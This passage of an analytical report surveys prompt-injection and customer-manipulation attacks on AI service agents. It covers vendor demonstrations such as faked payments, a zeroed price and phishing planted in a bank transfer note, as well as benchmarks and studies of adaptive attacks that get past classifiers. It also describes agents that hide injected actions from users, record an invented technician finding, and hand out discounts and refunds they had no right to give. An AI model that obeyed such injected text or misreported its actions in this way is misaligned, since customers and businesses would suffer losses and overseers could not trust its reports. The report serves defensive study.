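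Tenable tried to keep customers from seeing each other's bookings by giving the agent a function that returns only one reservation per call. When asked about a range of reservation numbers, the agent called the function several times and returned the card details for each reservation. Nothing limited the number of calls, but the more basic flaw was that no code checked whether a reservation belonged to the person asking for it. Tenable attributes the leak to prompt injection in its headline, but writes in the text that a "straightforward prompt" was enough. The leak is better described as the result of a missing authorisation check, the same flaw that Unit 42 built into its investment assistant.

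An injected instruction led Tenable's test agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. Tenable had given the agent permission to edit reservations so that customers could change their dates and the number of guests, but that permission covered the whole record, including the price. The agent had no payment function. In a real company, the loss would come later, when the billing system charged the customer the price in the record. An edit function that can change a price is therefore in effect a credit function, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as one.

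Microsoft had little to patch, because the excessive permissions came from the way Tenable had set up its agent. Tenable advises people who build such agents to move sensitive data out of the files an agent can read, and to restrict editing to the fields that customers have a reason to change.

In Akamai's demonstration, *From Recon to Free Flights*, Amit (2026) attacks "Varda", a fictional travel service whose agent can search for flights, book and cancel them, take payments, issue refunds and send email. Under its prompt, the agent must not confirm a booking unless a successful payment is on record. The attacker learns how the service works through ordinary conversation, then fakes a successful payment in the chat. The model treats the payment as real and calls the booking function.

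The booking service could still have stopped this by looking up the payment reference in the payments database. The reference was in the right format, and the service's designers had assumed that the agent would already have checked it, so the service confirmed a flight nobody had paid for. The attacker never needed the payment or refund functions, so a company that guarded only those two would have missed the loss.

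Amit mainly recommends that each service verify its own inputs. If the booking service had confirmed that the payment existed and covered this flight at this price, that check alone would have prevented the loss, despite the model's error. He also recommends software that watches conversations for signs of attack, which might help a company notice that someone is probing its agent. Akamai sells such software.

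### How an assistant can do harm without a payment call

bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The security company Blue41 tested the bank's own assistant, and Vissers and Van hamme report that a transfer of €0.02 was enough to attack it. The sender put instructions in the transfer's description. When the account holder later asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and, in a controlled demonstration, displayed what looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

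The harm lay in the assistant's reply. The assistant moved no money and called only the lookup that the customer had asked for. Unlike an ordinary phishing email, which comes from an unfamiliar address and tends to get details wrong, this message appeared inside the bank's app, could refer to real transactions, and arrived in reply to the customer's own question. If the customer entered a password on the attacker's page, the attacker might be able to use the account. The customer might also be persuaded to make a transfer personally. In either case, the bank's payment system would receive an order from the right account with valid credentials. Checks on the assistant's tool calls would not catch that order, because the assistant would not have placed it.

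A "read-only" assistant has no functions that can change records, but its replies can still cause harm when a person or a browser acts on them. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter about Zenity's conference talks in 2025, describes a demonstration in which a user asks Google's Gemini assistant for a supplier's bank details and gets the attacker's instead. Someone who trusted that answer would pay the wrong account through a legitimate payment screen. In ForcedLeak, the displayed reply itself carried the data out.

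bunq already had language filters in place. They missed the attack because the text resembled a normal transaction description and contained none of the stock phrases that such filters look for. Vissers and Van hamme show that a cruder version set off a filter with high confidence. They discussed several remedies with the bank, including withholding transaction descriptions when a question doesn't require them, restricting outbound links, and monitoring the assistant for unusual replies. Blue41 and bunq then confirmed together that the bank's changes worked, although the article does not specify which of the remedies bunq adopted.

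Restricting links looks especially useful against this attack, because a phishing message usually has to send the customer somewhere to type the password. Withholding payment descriptions from the assistant would remove the hostile text, but only when the customer's question can be answered without them. If a customer asks what a payment was for, the assistant still has to read whatever the sender wrote.

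### Who is writing to the agent

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, examined deployed support agents and presented his findings at the DEF CON security conference in 2026. Companies paid more than $50,000 in rewards for flaws he found over a few weekends. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes how the weak point was often the way an agent established who was writing to it.

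Some agents trusted the sender's name on an email, which a sender can forge. In other systems, two components interpreted the same address differently, so one verified the attacker while the other opened the victim's account. Other services asked for a one-time code but did not reliably limit the number of guesses. Automated phone lines often had weaker checks than the chat, even though they gave access to the same accounts. With failures like these, the model can follow its instructions and still help an attacker, because the surrounding software has identified the attacker as the account holder.

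This makes the usual advice to limit an agent to the current customer's records less reassuring. If Ines's retailer restricts each conversation to one account, a stranger whom the software mistakes for Ines still gets her records and credits, although the restriction protects every other customer.

De Ceukelaire also describes a forged approval. An attacker writes an email containing a fake earlier exchange in which a member of staff agreed to a refund, and the agent treats it as genuine and refunds $4,200. The example uses a placeholder company name, so the amount is not evidence of a real loss. As in Varda's false payment example, the model treats text in the conversation as proof of an event that the company could have checked in its own records.

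Human review does not necessarily prevent prompt injection. De Ceukelaire found that a person and an agent can receive different content from the same email, so the person may approve a request that looks harmless while the agent acts on something else. Since August 2025, Salesforce has relied on human confirmation for several sensitive actions. These include updates to customers' contact details, order cancellations and password resets, according to its *Security Advisories*, which give prompt injection as the reason.

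Earlier that month, Zenity's *Pwn the Enterprise* described an attack in which text in a public support form caused Salesforce's Einstein assistant to replace the email addresses of a company's contacts when an employee asked about open cases. The company's later messages to its customers would have gone to the attacker. Salesforce had told Zenity that it knew of the problem and was working on it. Salesforce's advisories do not mention Zenity, so only the timing connects them to Zenity's findings.

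Confirmation would help against that attack, since the employee had asked a question and would have no reason to approve a change of address. It helps much less when the attacker is the one asked to confirm, because a customer who typed an injection to cancel an order or reset a password will confirm the action.

### Entry points, authority and missing checks

The table lists the tests side by side. Its last column gives the check that would have prevented each result or come closest to preventing it.

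| Test | Target | Entry point | Authority used | Result | Missing or faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey-style agent, Zenity Labs | Replica on a test system | Email from anyone | The agent's access to the CRM and to email | Test customer records emailed out | Whether the records concern the recipient |
| ForcedLeak, The Hacker News | Product on sale | Public enquiry form | The agent's access to enquiries, once an employee used it | Enquiry data sent to an outside server | Who now owned an approved domain |
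| SalesBleed, Poireault | Product on sale | Public enquiry form | The access of the employee using the agent | Company names and deal sizes | Correct comparison with the approved list |
| Travel agent, Tenable | Own demonstration, invented data | Chat | The agent's right to read and edit all reservations | Card details, a price of $0 | Ownership of the reservation; a locked price field |
| Varda, Amit | Fictional service | Chat | The agent's right to book | An unpaid flight | Whether the payment existed |
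| bunq, Vissers and Van hamme | The bank's own assistant | Description of a transfer | Access to the customer's account data, and the bank's credibility | A phishing message | Limits on links in replies |
| Support agents, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire | Services in use | Mainly email | The rights of the impersonated customer | Account data and unauthorised actions | Proof of who was writing |

The businesses could not have closed most of these entry points, because a company wants enquiries from strangers and a bank has to accept descriptions written by other people. They also could not have withdrawn all of the agents' authority, since an agent that may not read reservations cannot answer questions about them. But they could have narrowed that authority. Tenable's agent needed to change dates but not prices, and to read only one customer's reservation at a time.

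Ordinary code could do most of the missing checks by comparing records, for example to confirm that a reservation belongs to the logged-in customer or that a payment reference exists. Such code would only partly cover the bunq case. It could restrict links to outside pages, but a reply without a link could still mislead the customer, and checking for that requires judging what the reply says.

Three of the tests, by Zenity, Tenable and Akamai, began with the agent revealing its tools or rules. Tenable's agent refused at first but gave a full list when the researchers rephrased the question. A company may want to keep such information private because it makes an attack easier to plan, but Amit is right to advise against designs that depend on the model keeping a secret. The check on payments would still have been missing if Varda had never described its functions.

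### What vendor tests are worth as evidence

Many of the testers sell protection against such attacks. Zenity attacked Copilot Studio agents and sells a product that intercepts their tool calls. Tenable's article ends with an advertisement for its AI security product, and Akamai's article recommends the company's own firewall. Blue41 published the bunq test as a case study of its work for a client. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), written by independent specialists in Microsoft's software, expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because it considers so many of them overhyped, but it calls Zenity's findings "sobering reading".

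A commercial motive does not make a result false, and companies with the opposite interest confirmed several of these results. Microsoft reproduced Zenity's finding and paid for it. Salesforce changed its product after ForcedLeak and again after SalesBleed, and the companies that rewarded De Ceukelaire had no reason to pay for flaws that weren't real. No outside company had to accept that the flaw was real in Tenable's and Akamai's tests. Their demonstrations are best read as worked examples of a design error, and they offer no data on how common the error is among real travel companies.

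None of the tests gives an attack success rate. Researchers can try many wordings and publish the one that worked, and a firm that fails to break an agent is unlikely to write about it. Buyers therefore can't use the published cases to judge how often attacks succeed or which platform is safer. Salesforce may appear repeatedly here because its security is weak, but it may equally be because it has many customers and researchers pay it more attention. A single success is still informative when an attacker can retry cheaply, as at bunq, where each further attempt would have cost two cents.

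Zenity built its replica from what Microsoft and McKinsey had made public, and McKinsey's original may have had approval steps or limits on outgoing email that a promotional video would leave out. Zenity states, however, that the original accepted email from anyone, as the replica did. The test showed that Copilot Studio let a builder create such an agent and that Microsoft's filters in early 2025 did not protect it. It remains unknown whether anyone could have extracted records from McKinsey's system.

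Press coverage sometimes left out these limits. Mitchell writes that, according to Zenity, more than 3,500 public agents "remain wide open" to similar attacks. *Pwn the Enterprise* gives nearly the same number, but as a count of the Copilot Studio agents that the researchers had found on the internet. Finding an agent is much easier than breaking into it, and some of the 3,500 may have had no access to customer records. ForcedLeak's severity score of 9.4 out of 10 is also easy to misread. It rates how bad the flaw could be for an affected company, not how many companies lost data.

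Reports that a vendor has fixed a problem also need careful reading. *Pwn the Enterprise* marks the Copilot Studio flaw as fixed, meaning that the injection the researchers used no longer works. A filter can meet that narrow standard by recognising one text. Salesforce's change after ForcedLeak went further, because it restricted where displayed replies could send data, whatever the injection's wording. Zenity had to exploit a defect in the restriction to get around it.

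## Experiments in which the customer manipulates the agent

Controlled experiments can provide the attack success rates that the vendor tests lack, because they run the same attacks against several agents and count how many work. In the experiments below, the attacker is the customer and types everything into the chat. The success rates range from a few per cent to 80%, partly because some researchers count a reply that promises a refund as a success, while others count only a call to the function that pays it.

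### Promised concessions

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent the same 100 scripted messages to five models: DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The messages cover 10 service domains, including an airline, a hotel, a bank and a healthcare portal, and each seeks a benefit that the customer has no right to. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it followed the customer's injected instruction. An attack counted as successful if the score was at least 4.

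Attacks succeeded most often against airline support, at a rate of about 0.56, followed by the hotel at about 0.28. The rates were about 0.13 to 0.17 for the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline, and 0.02 to 0.06 for housing, healthcare and second-hand sales. Each domain had only about ten messages, so the airline's rate may reflect those particular messages as much as anything about airlines. Zhang also warns against assuming that the ranking holds universally.

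Zhang used logistic regression to estimate how often manipulation succeeded against each model, adjusting for the domain and the judge. The adjusted success rates were 0.265 for DeepSeek v3.2, 0.225 for GPT-5, 0.140 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.085 for GPT-4o and 0.065 for Claude Opus 4.1. The adjustment should matter little, because every model answered the same messages. The confidence intervals for DeepSeek and GPT-5 overlap, so either could be the weaker model. GPT-5 was manipulated successfully more often than the older GPT-4o, so upgrading the model may not make an agent safer.

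Both judges were also among the five models tested, so each graded its own replies. Zhang recommends checking such scores against a human-labelled sample. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the rates are weak evidence of how an agent launched today would behave.

The messages use five families of techniques: role play, obfuscation, payload splitting, adversarial suffixes and instruction manipulation. Payload splitting, which divides an instruction into parts that look harmless separately, worked best, with an adjusted rate of 0.262. Adversarial suffixes reached 0.193, and role play and obfuscation each reached 0.123. Instruction manipulation had the lowest rate, 0.102, but Zhang calls this family "prompt leakage" in the results, so it is somewhat unclear what it contains. The two judges ranked the families in the same order.

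The study's main limit is that Zhang scored only the first reply and gave the models no tools to run. A top-scoring reply might tell the customer that a refund is on its way, but the model could not issue one, so the rates measure promises rather than payments. They could overstate the refunds a real company would pay, because its code might reject a refund the model had agreed to, or understate them, because a real customer can keep arguing after a refusal. A promise still exposes the company to a loss, because the customer may hold the company to it, but this differs from having already paid the money.

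### Executed calls that break policy

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, 2025) adapts τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent for an airline or a retailer follows a written policy and uses functions that read and change a test database. The simulated customers in τ-bench don't try to manipulate the agent, so the researchers needed customers who want something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that does not qualify.

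For the airline, they ran the 50 original tasks with an agent that had no policy and compared its calls with the correct ones. They inspected the differences by hand and kept 20 tasks in which the customer's request would break a rule. For the retailer, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, which produced 30 more tasks. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. An agent that became confused and did nothing therefore counted as having resisted, although it would fail an ordinary test of competence.

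The simulated attacker, called CRAFT, has access to the company's policy. It uses several models to find the rules that block the customer's request and to plan what the customer should claim and leave out. When GPT-4o played both the attacker and the airline's agent, 70.0% of attempts succeeded. A customer who asked for the same things without a strategy succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. Much of the problem was therefore that the agent applied its policy badly even without skilled deception.

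Knowing the policy helped the attacker. CRAFT's success rate fell to 55.0% without the component that analyses the policy. Most retailers must publish their refund rules, which gives every customer the same help. This is hardly a reason to hide the rules, but testing an agent with customers who don't know them will make it look safer than it is.

A customer can also start a new chat and try again. Nakash and colleagues ran each task four times and estimated the chance that at least one attempt would work. The chance was 85.0% for the airline agent running on GPT-4o and 100% for Qwen2.5, an open model against which 80.0% of single attempts worked.

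The agents did much better in the retail tests, where GPT-4o skipped authentication in 2.5% of CRAFT's attempts and Qwen2.5 in 31.7%. The retailer's agent had a function for verifying customers and a clear rule to use it, whereas the airline's agent could accept a customer's claims without checking them. This probably explains part of the gap, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

Nakash and colleagues also tested three changes to the prompt as defences: telling the model that the policy outranks the customer, repeating the whole policy before each reply, and repeating only the relevant parts. Repeating the relevant parts worked best, but CRAFT's chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts still averaged above 80% across five agents.

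### Newer models and stricter counting

*TACT-Bench*, from November 2026, is the closest successor. It tests newer models, and its simulated customer can learn the policy only from the agent's replies. The agent works for a retailer and has 33 functions that run against a database. The benchmark includes 17 kinds of attack, each in nine versions with different names, orders and amounts.

Its headline failure rates, which range from 28% to 48%, include failures other than successful attacks. In many tasks, once the agent has refused the forbidden request, the customer asks for something permitted, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account. An agent that doesn't complete this request also fails the task. The table shows each outcome as a percentage of all attacks on each model.

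| Agent's model | Headline failure rate | Called a forbidden function | Made another unauthorised change | Only failed to complete the permitted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.5 | 21.6 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1 | 20.9 | 2.6 | 23.5 |
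| Mistral Large 3 | 48.4 | 22.9 | 2.0 | 23.5 |

Nearly four fifths of Claude Opus 4.8's failures left a customer without permitted help and gave the attacker nothing. For a company worried about losses, the relevant rates are about 6% for Claude, 12% to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, and 23% to 25% for the three open models. The last column barely varies between models, so the models that resisted attacks better were about as helpful afterwards as the others.

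These rates are well below the 70% that CRAFT reached, but the tasks and attackers differ, so the difference does not measure progress. Small gaps between models also mean little, because nine versions of one attack are not nine independent tests. Some gaps are too large for this to matter, such as when customers tried to return goods after the deadline. The three open models failed in 89% to 100% of those cases, and the other three never failed.

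Agents also failed more often when the customer had first made a genuine, unrelated request in the same conversation. The average headline failure rate rose from 39% to 56%. *TACT-Bench* tested resending the full policy before the attack in two models, and this did not reduce the failure rate in either. Part of the rise may come from agents withholding permitted help, so it doesn't show how many more forbidden calls they made.

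*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) is a similar test for banking, with 107 attempted frauds. The agents had 17 functions and a library of 698 policy documents. In preliminary results, four models handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the attempts safely. To pass, an agent also had to recognise the fraud and, if it referred the case to a person, give the right reason, so the remainder is not an attack success rate. But an AI judge graded only the transcripts, with no automatic check of the function calls, so an agent could move the money and still pass by writing a cautious reply.

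Those results came from agents that received the relevant policy documents whenever they searched. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the right document itself, the share of cases it handled safely fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. An agent that resists persuasion can still allow a forbidden payment if it doesn't find the rule against it.

### A shop with real goods

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, ran a field experiment with real customers who, unlike simulated ones, could gain from a discount. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices in the checkout system and talked to staff over Slack.

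Staff talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers had made the cubes popular, but the low prices were Claudius's own mistake, because it quoted them without doing any research. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

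The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but its training to refuse evidently did not extend to bad deals. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too quick to agree to customers' requests.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, and collect payment before placing an order. A human still had to approve purchases from suppliers. New instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The shop largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money.

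Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up the entire revenue from a sale. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

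Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and staff were growing tired of asking for deals, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Claudius also remained easy to mislead. One employee claimed, without evidence, to be reporting a whole department's votes on a name for the chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

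Anthropic then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases. According to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), a reporter cited an invented company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, and it set every price to zero. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius also ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and that the trial ended after three weeks. These customers were trying to break the shop and risked nothing by lying, so their success doesn't show how often ordinary shoppers would try. But Claudius controlled the prices, and its concessions took effect without anyone else's approval.

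### Why a filter may miss a dishonest customer

An injection classifier looks for commands, so it would miss a lie like the one told by the caller who made up an approval for store credit. OpenAI writes that to stop a well-developed attack, a filter has to detect a lie, "often without necessary context".

In the airline tests, attempts to override the agent's instructions succeeded 47.5% of the time against GPT-4o. That is only slightly more often than plain requests, and much less often than CRAFT's planned false claims. Injection classifiers are built to catch override attempts, so even a perfect one would not have stopped CRAFT, the most successful attack.

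The missing context is often in the company's records. In one *TACT-Bench* transcript, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 receives the same false claim of an approval, looks up the account, finds no approval and refuses. It keeps refusing through a long series of further arguments, then completes the permitted refund. A different model might have skipped the lookup, so companies also put eligibility rules in code.

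A record is good evidence only if the agent cannot create it based solely on what the customer says. In another transcript, a customer wants a replacement for a damaged sofa without returning the old one. The policy requires a technician to inspect the sofa first. The agent ships the replacement and records a technician's finding as the reason, although no technician has visited. Code that checked only whether a reason was given would accept this record, and an auditor might too, months later. The check has to use a finding that the technician entered.

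Checking account records doesn't catch every case either. In some of Pai and Xian's tasks, a verified customer asks for a transfer between their own accounts, which the bank would normally allow. But the customer has already admitted in the conversation that the money belongs to other people, and that admission is the only evidence against the transfer. A bank that only compared the agent's tool calls with its database would miss it, so something also has to read the conversation. Cases where customers move other people's money were the hardest for every model in the study, and none handled more than two of the nine safely.

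## Experiments with instructions hidden in data, and tests of language filters

In the experiments on indirect injection, the customer is honest and the attacker's text is in data such as the courier note on Ines's order, whereas in those on dishonest customers the attacker typed everything into the chat. Researchers plant the attacker's text in the data of a simulated company and count how often the agent acts on it. They have tested language filters in the same way, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker has adapted to the filter.

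### How the experiments work

Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In a banking case, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The researchers put the attacker's instructions in data that the agent must read to do the user's task. The agent uses simulated functions to read and change the records of an invented bank.

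When the agent has finished, ordinary code inspects the records and separately scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. An agent can do both or neither. Both scores are necessary because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use an AI judge because an injection that misled the agent might also mislead the judge.

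The simulated bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injected goals, which combine into 144 test cases. Three other settings (an office workspace, a Slack team and a travel agency) bring the total to 629.

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. A standard injection succeeded nearly half the time against GPT-4o. More capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker ones tried to follow the attacker's instructions and made mistakes. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is incompetent. By 2026, capable models were resisting attacks better. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used 80 of the task pairs and found that automated attacks succeeded about 5% of the time against GPT-5 and 45% against Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

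Debenedetti and colleagues also tried a restriction in which the model chose the functions it needed before reading any outside data and could use no others afterwards. This reduced successful attacks to 7.5%. It worked mostly where the user's task only required reading and the attacker's goal required a change. In 17% of the cases, the functions for the user's task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent paying a bill needs the transfer function, so the attacker only has to change where the money goes.

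Researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in the same four settings.

### Attacks that leave a normal reply

An attack success rate does not measure whether the customer would have noticed the attack. Suppose a customer asks where her parcel is, and a planted instruction makes the agent email her order history to a stranger. The agent might tell her that it sent the email, so that she can complain at once, or it might tell her only that the parcel arrives on Thursday, which would give her no sign of the attack.

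In *Will the User Ever Know?* (August 2026), Lee, Kim and Lee call a successful attack covert if the agent's final reply does not reveal it. They first examined 2,087 successful attacks of existing kinds. In 71% of the cases where the reply revealed the attack, the agent had stopped working after the injected action. In 68% of the covert cases, it had returned to the user's task before replying.

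Their explanation is that an agent's final reply tends to describe the last thing it did. The reply mentions a transfer to a stranger if that was the agent's last action, but if the agent has since returned to the customer's question, the reply answers the question instead. The customer sees the reply but not the function calls, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

Lee and colleagues then designed an attack that favours the covert outcome and ran it on 949 task pairs from a newer version of the benchmark. The 320 additional pairs are all in the office workspace, so banking still has 144. The table gives the results without any defence, as percentages of the pairs in each group.

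| Agent's model | All pairs: attack succeeded | All pairs: succeeded covertly | Banking: attack succeeded | Banking: succeeded covertly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 36.0 | 88.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 23.8 | 65.3 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5 | 17.9 | 65.3 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8 | 38.5 | 57.6 | 29.2 |

Attacks succeeded more often in banking than the overall rates suggest, because the office tasks make up more than half of the pairs and were the hardest to attack. But the agents also disclosed a larger share of the banking attacks. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because payments and similar actions produce confirmations, which the agent then repeats to the user.

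They also tested five defences. A classifier that screened function results reduced the attack success rate to between 7% and 12%, depending on the model. Task Shield, which blocks proposed calls that it judges not to serve the user's request, reduced it to between 4% and 20%. The other three defences, which change the prompt, were much less effective. Putting marks around outside data made no difference or increased the success rate for three of the four models. A warning to ignore instructions in function results clearly helped only with Gemini. Repeating the user's request after each result worked best of the three but still left success rates of 17% to 41%.

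Between 74% and 96% of the attacks that got past Task Shield were covert, a larger share than without any defence. A company that adds such a check will suffer fewer successful attacks, but its customers will notice a smaller proportion of them. A fall in complaints is therefore not a reliable measure of how well the check works.

In a separate test of data theft against Llama 3.3, an older kind of attack succeeded more often than the new one (46% versus 39%), but the agent disclosed the older attack every time.

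"Covert" refers only to the agent's reply. The attack often spoiled the user's task too, with Qwen's rate of correctly completed tasks falling from 90% to 35%. A customer might notice a wrong answer, see the payment on her statement, or get a notice from the bank's payment system, which sends one regardless of what the model writes. GPT-4o decided which replies counted as covert, although Lee and colleagues checked a sample against human reviewers and found good agreement. All four target models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to how an agent launched now would behave. The explanation for covert attacks should apply better to newer agents, since it depends on how agents compose their replies.

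### A test with live accounts

A simulated bank leaves out much of the software that surrounds a real agent, including the code that identifies a message's sender to the model. In *LivePI*, published in May 2026, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban tested an agent called OpenClaw on a real server. They gave it a browser, working test accounts for email and three chat services, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. Their 169 cases cover five attacker goals, including transferring cryptocurrency and emailing private information to an outsider. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted text had influenced the agent and the goal was achieved, which they verified from records such as sent emails and transactions.

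Without added defences, attacks succeeded on average in 29.6% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.8% with GLM-5, 27.2% with GPT-5.3-Codex, 16.6% with Kimi K2.5 and 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. Success rates varied greatly depending on where the text appeared. All 15 attacks in group chats worked against all five models, while success rates for attacks by email ranged from 2% to 20%.

Five quite different models failed every time, so the cause was probably outside them. Zhao and colleagues read OpenClaw's code and found that it gave group-chat messages the same label as the user's own messages, while function results had a separate label. The model therefore received a stranger's words as if its owner had written them. As in the Bankr transfer, training a model to distrust outside data would not have been enough, because the software had already presented the text as a trusted person's.

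Fifteen of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 occurred in group chats. Outside group chats, attacks succeeded in 3 of 154 cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 31 of 154 against GPT-5.3-Codex. So a company's choice of model can matter a good deal, provided that the company's own code labels messages correctly.

OpenClaw is a personal assistant with wide access to its owner's machine, while a retailer's agent with three functions gives an attacker far less access. Some of the groups of attacks are also small. Attacks through links to code repositories nearly always worked, but there were only four per model. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. They also tested a check on tool calls before execution, but the rates here are for the agent without it.

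### Filters against attackers who adapt

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a classifier from the company Protect AI and found that it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to about 8%. Lee and colleagues found a similar rate two years later with a classifier from the same company. Neither study used attacks written to get past the classifier.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, using both automated methods and human attackers. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, including the Protect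 AI classifier.

All the types of defence failed. Two defences that change the prompt, one by marking data and the other by repeating the user's request, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Another, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of standard attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Of four classifiers, the most resistant let through 71% of attacks. MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it makes the same tool calls, failed 76% of the time against attackers who knew nothing about it and 95% against those who knew its design.

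Better training may not stop classifiers from confusing attacks with legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues report that many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful and did not openly contradict the user. A text that presents the attacker's goal as a routine company procedure looks much like a real procedure, so a classifier strict enough to block the fake will often block the real one too. The 2024 classifier already flagged so much harmless text that the agent completed considerably fewer ordinary tasks. For a retailer, such errors mean that the agent turns away customers with valid requests.

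These figures apply to a determined attacker, whom Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave a large computing budget. They did not measure how much effort it took to break each defence. Their automated attacks on the classifiers also had access to the classifier's rating of how suspicious each text was, which a stranger writing to a retailer normally can't see. However, this advantage was not essential. In a competition that gave only limited feedback, more than 500 people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

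The study therefore gives no reason to switch filters off, and Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful but limited because they stop unsophisticated attacks with little overhead. But it shows that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of known attacks is poor evidence about attackers who can change their text. The same objection applies to the covert-injection study, where the classifier and Task Shield would probably have done worse against an attack written with those defences in mind.

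Work in 2026 partly qualifies these findings. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, so an attacker cannot simply prepare on a free model. They conclude that needing access to the target is still a meaningful barrier. That barrier is lower for customer-facing agents than for most others, because they answer anybody who opens a chat. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security, organised a large public competition in indirect injection. According to Hofer and colleagues, a recent competition of this kind found that all families of models remained vulnerable, though attacks on open models again often failed against the leading ones.

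Another approach is to stop the model from writing free text. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested Jev, a model that can only pick from a list of actions that the surrounding software supplies. In 510 cases, planted text made it choose the attacker's action 1.8% of the time. When the attacker could adapt the text using the probabilities that Jev reports, the rate rose to 3.5%. The rates are low, but the attacker's action has to be on the list for the test to work, and in practice it often will be, since a retailer's agent, for example, must be able to choose "issue credit". Wu and Lim measured only the choice of action at a single step, so their result does not cover an agent that picks the right function but passes it the wrong amount or account number.

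### What developers report for current models

Developers publish their own prompt injection results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. They differ in what they disclose, and an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed.

The injection tests in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 include one from Gray Swan, a security company, that measures indirect injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

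Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts when the model was writing code, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards, compared with 0.5% on Gray Swan's general test. Without safeguards, the model did even worse as a browser agent. For Opus 5 in a browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but even if those scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try, it is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% of scenarios. None of these settings is a support desk with a credit function, so a retailer can't estimate its own risk from these figures.

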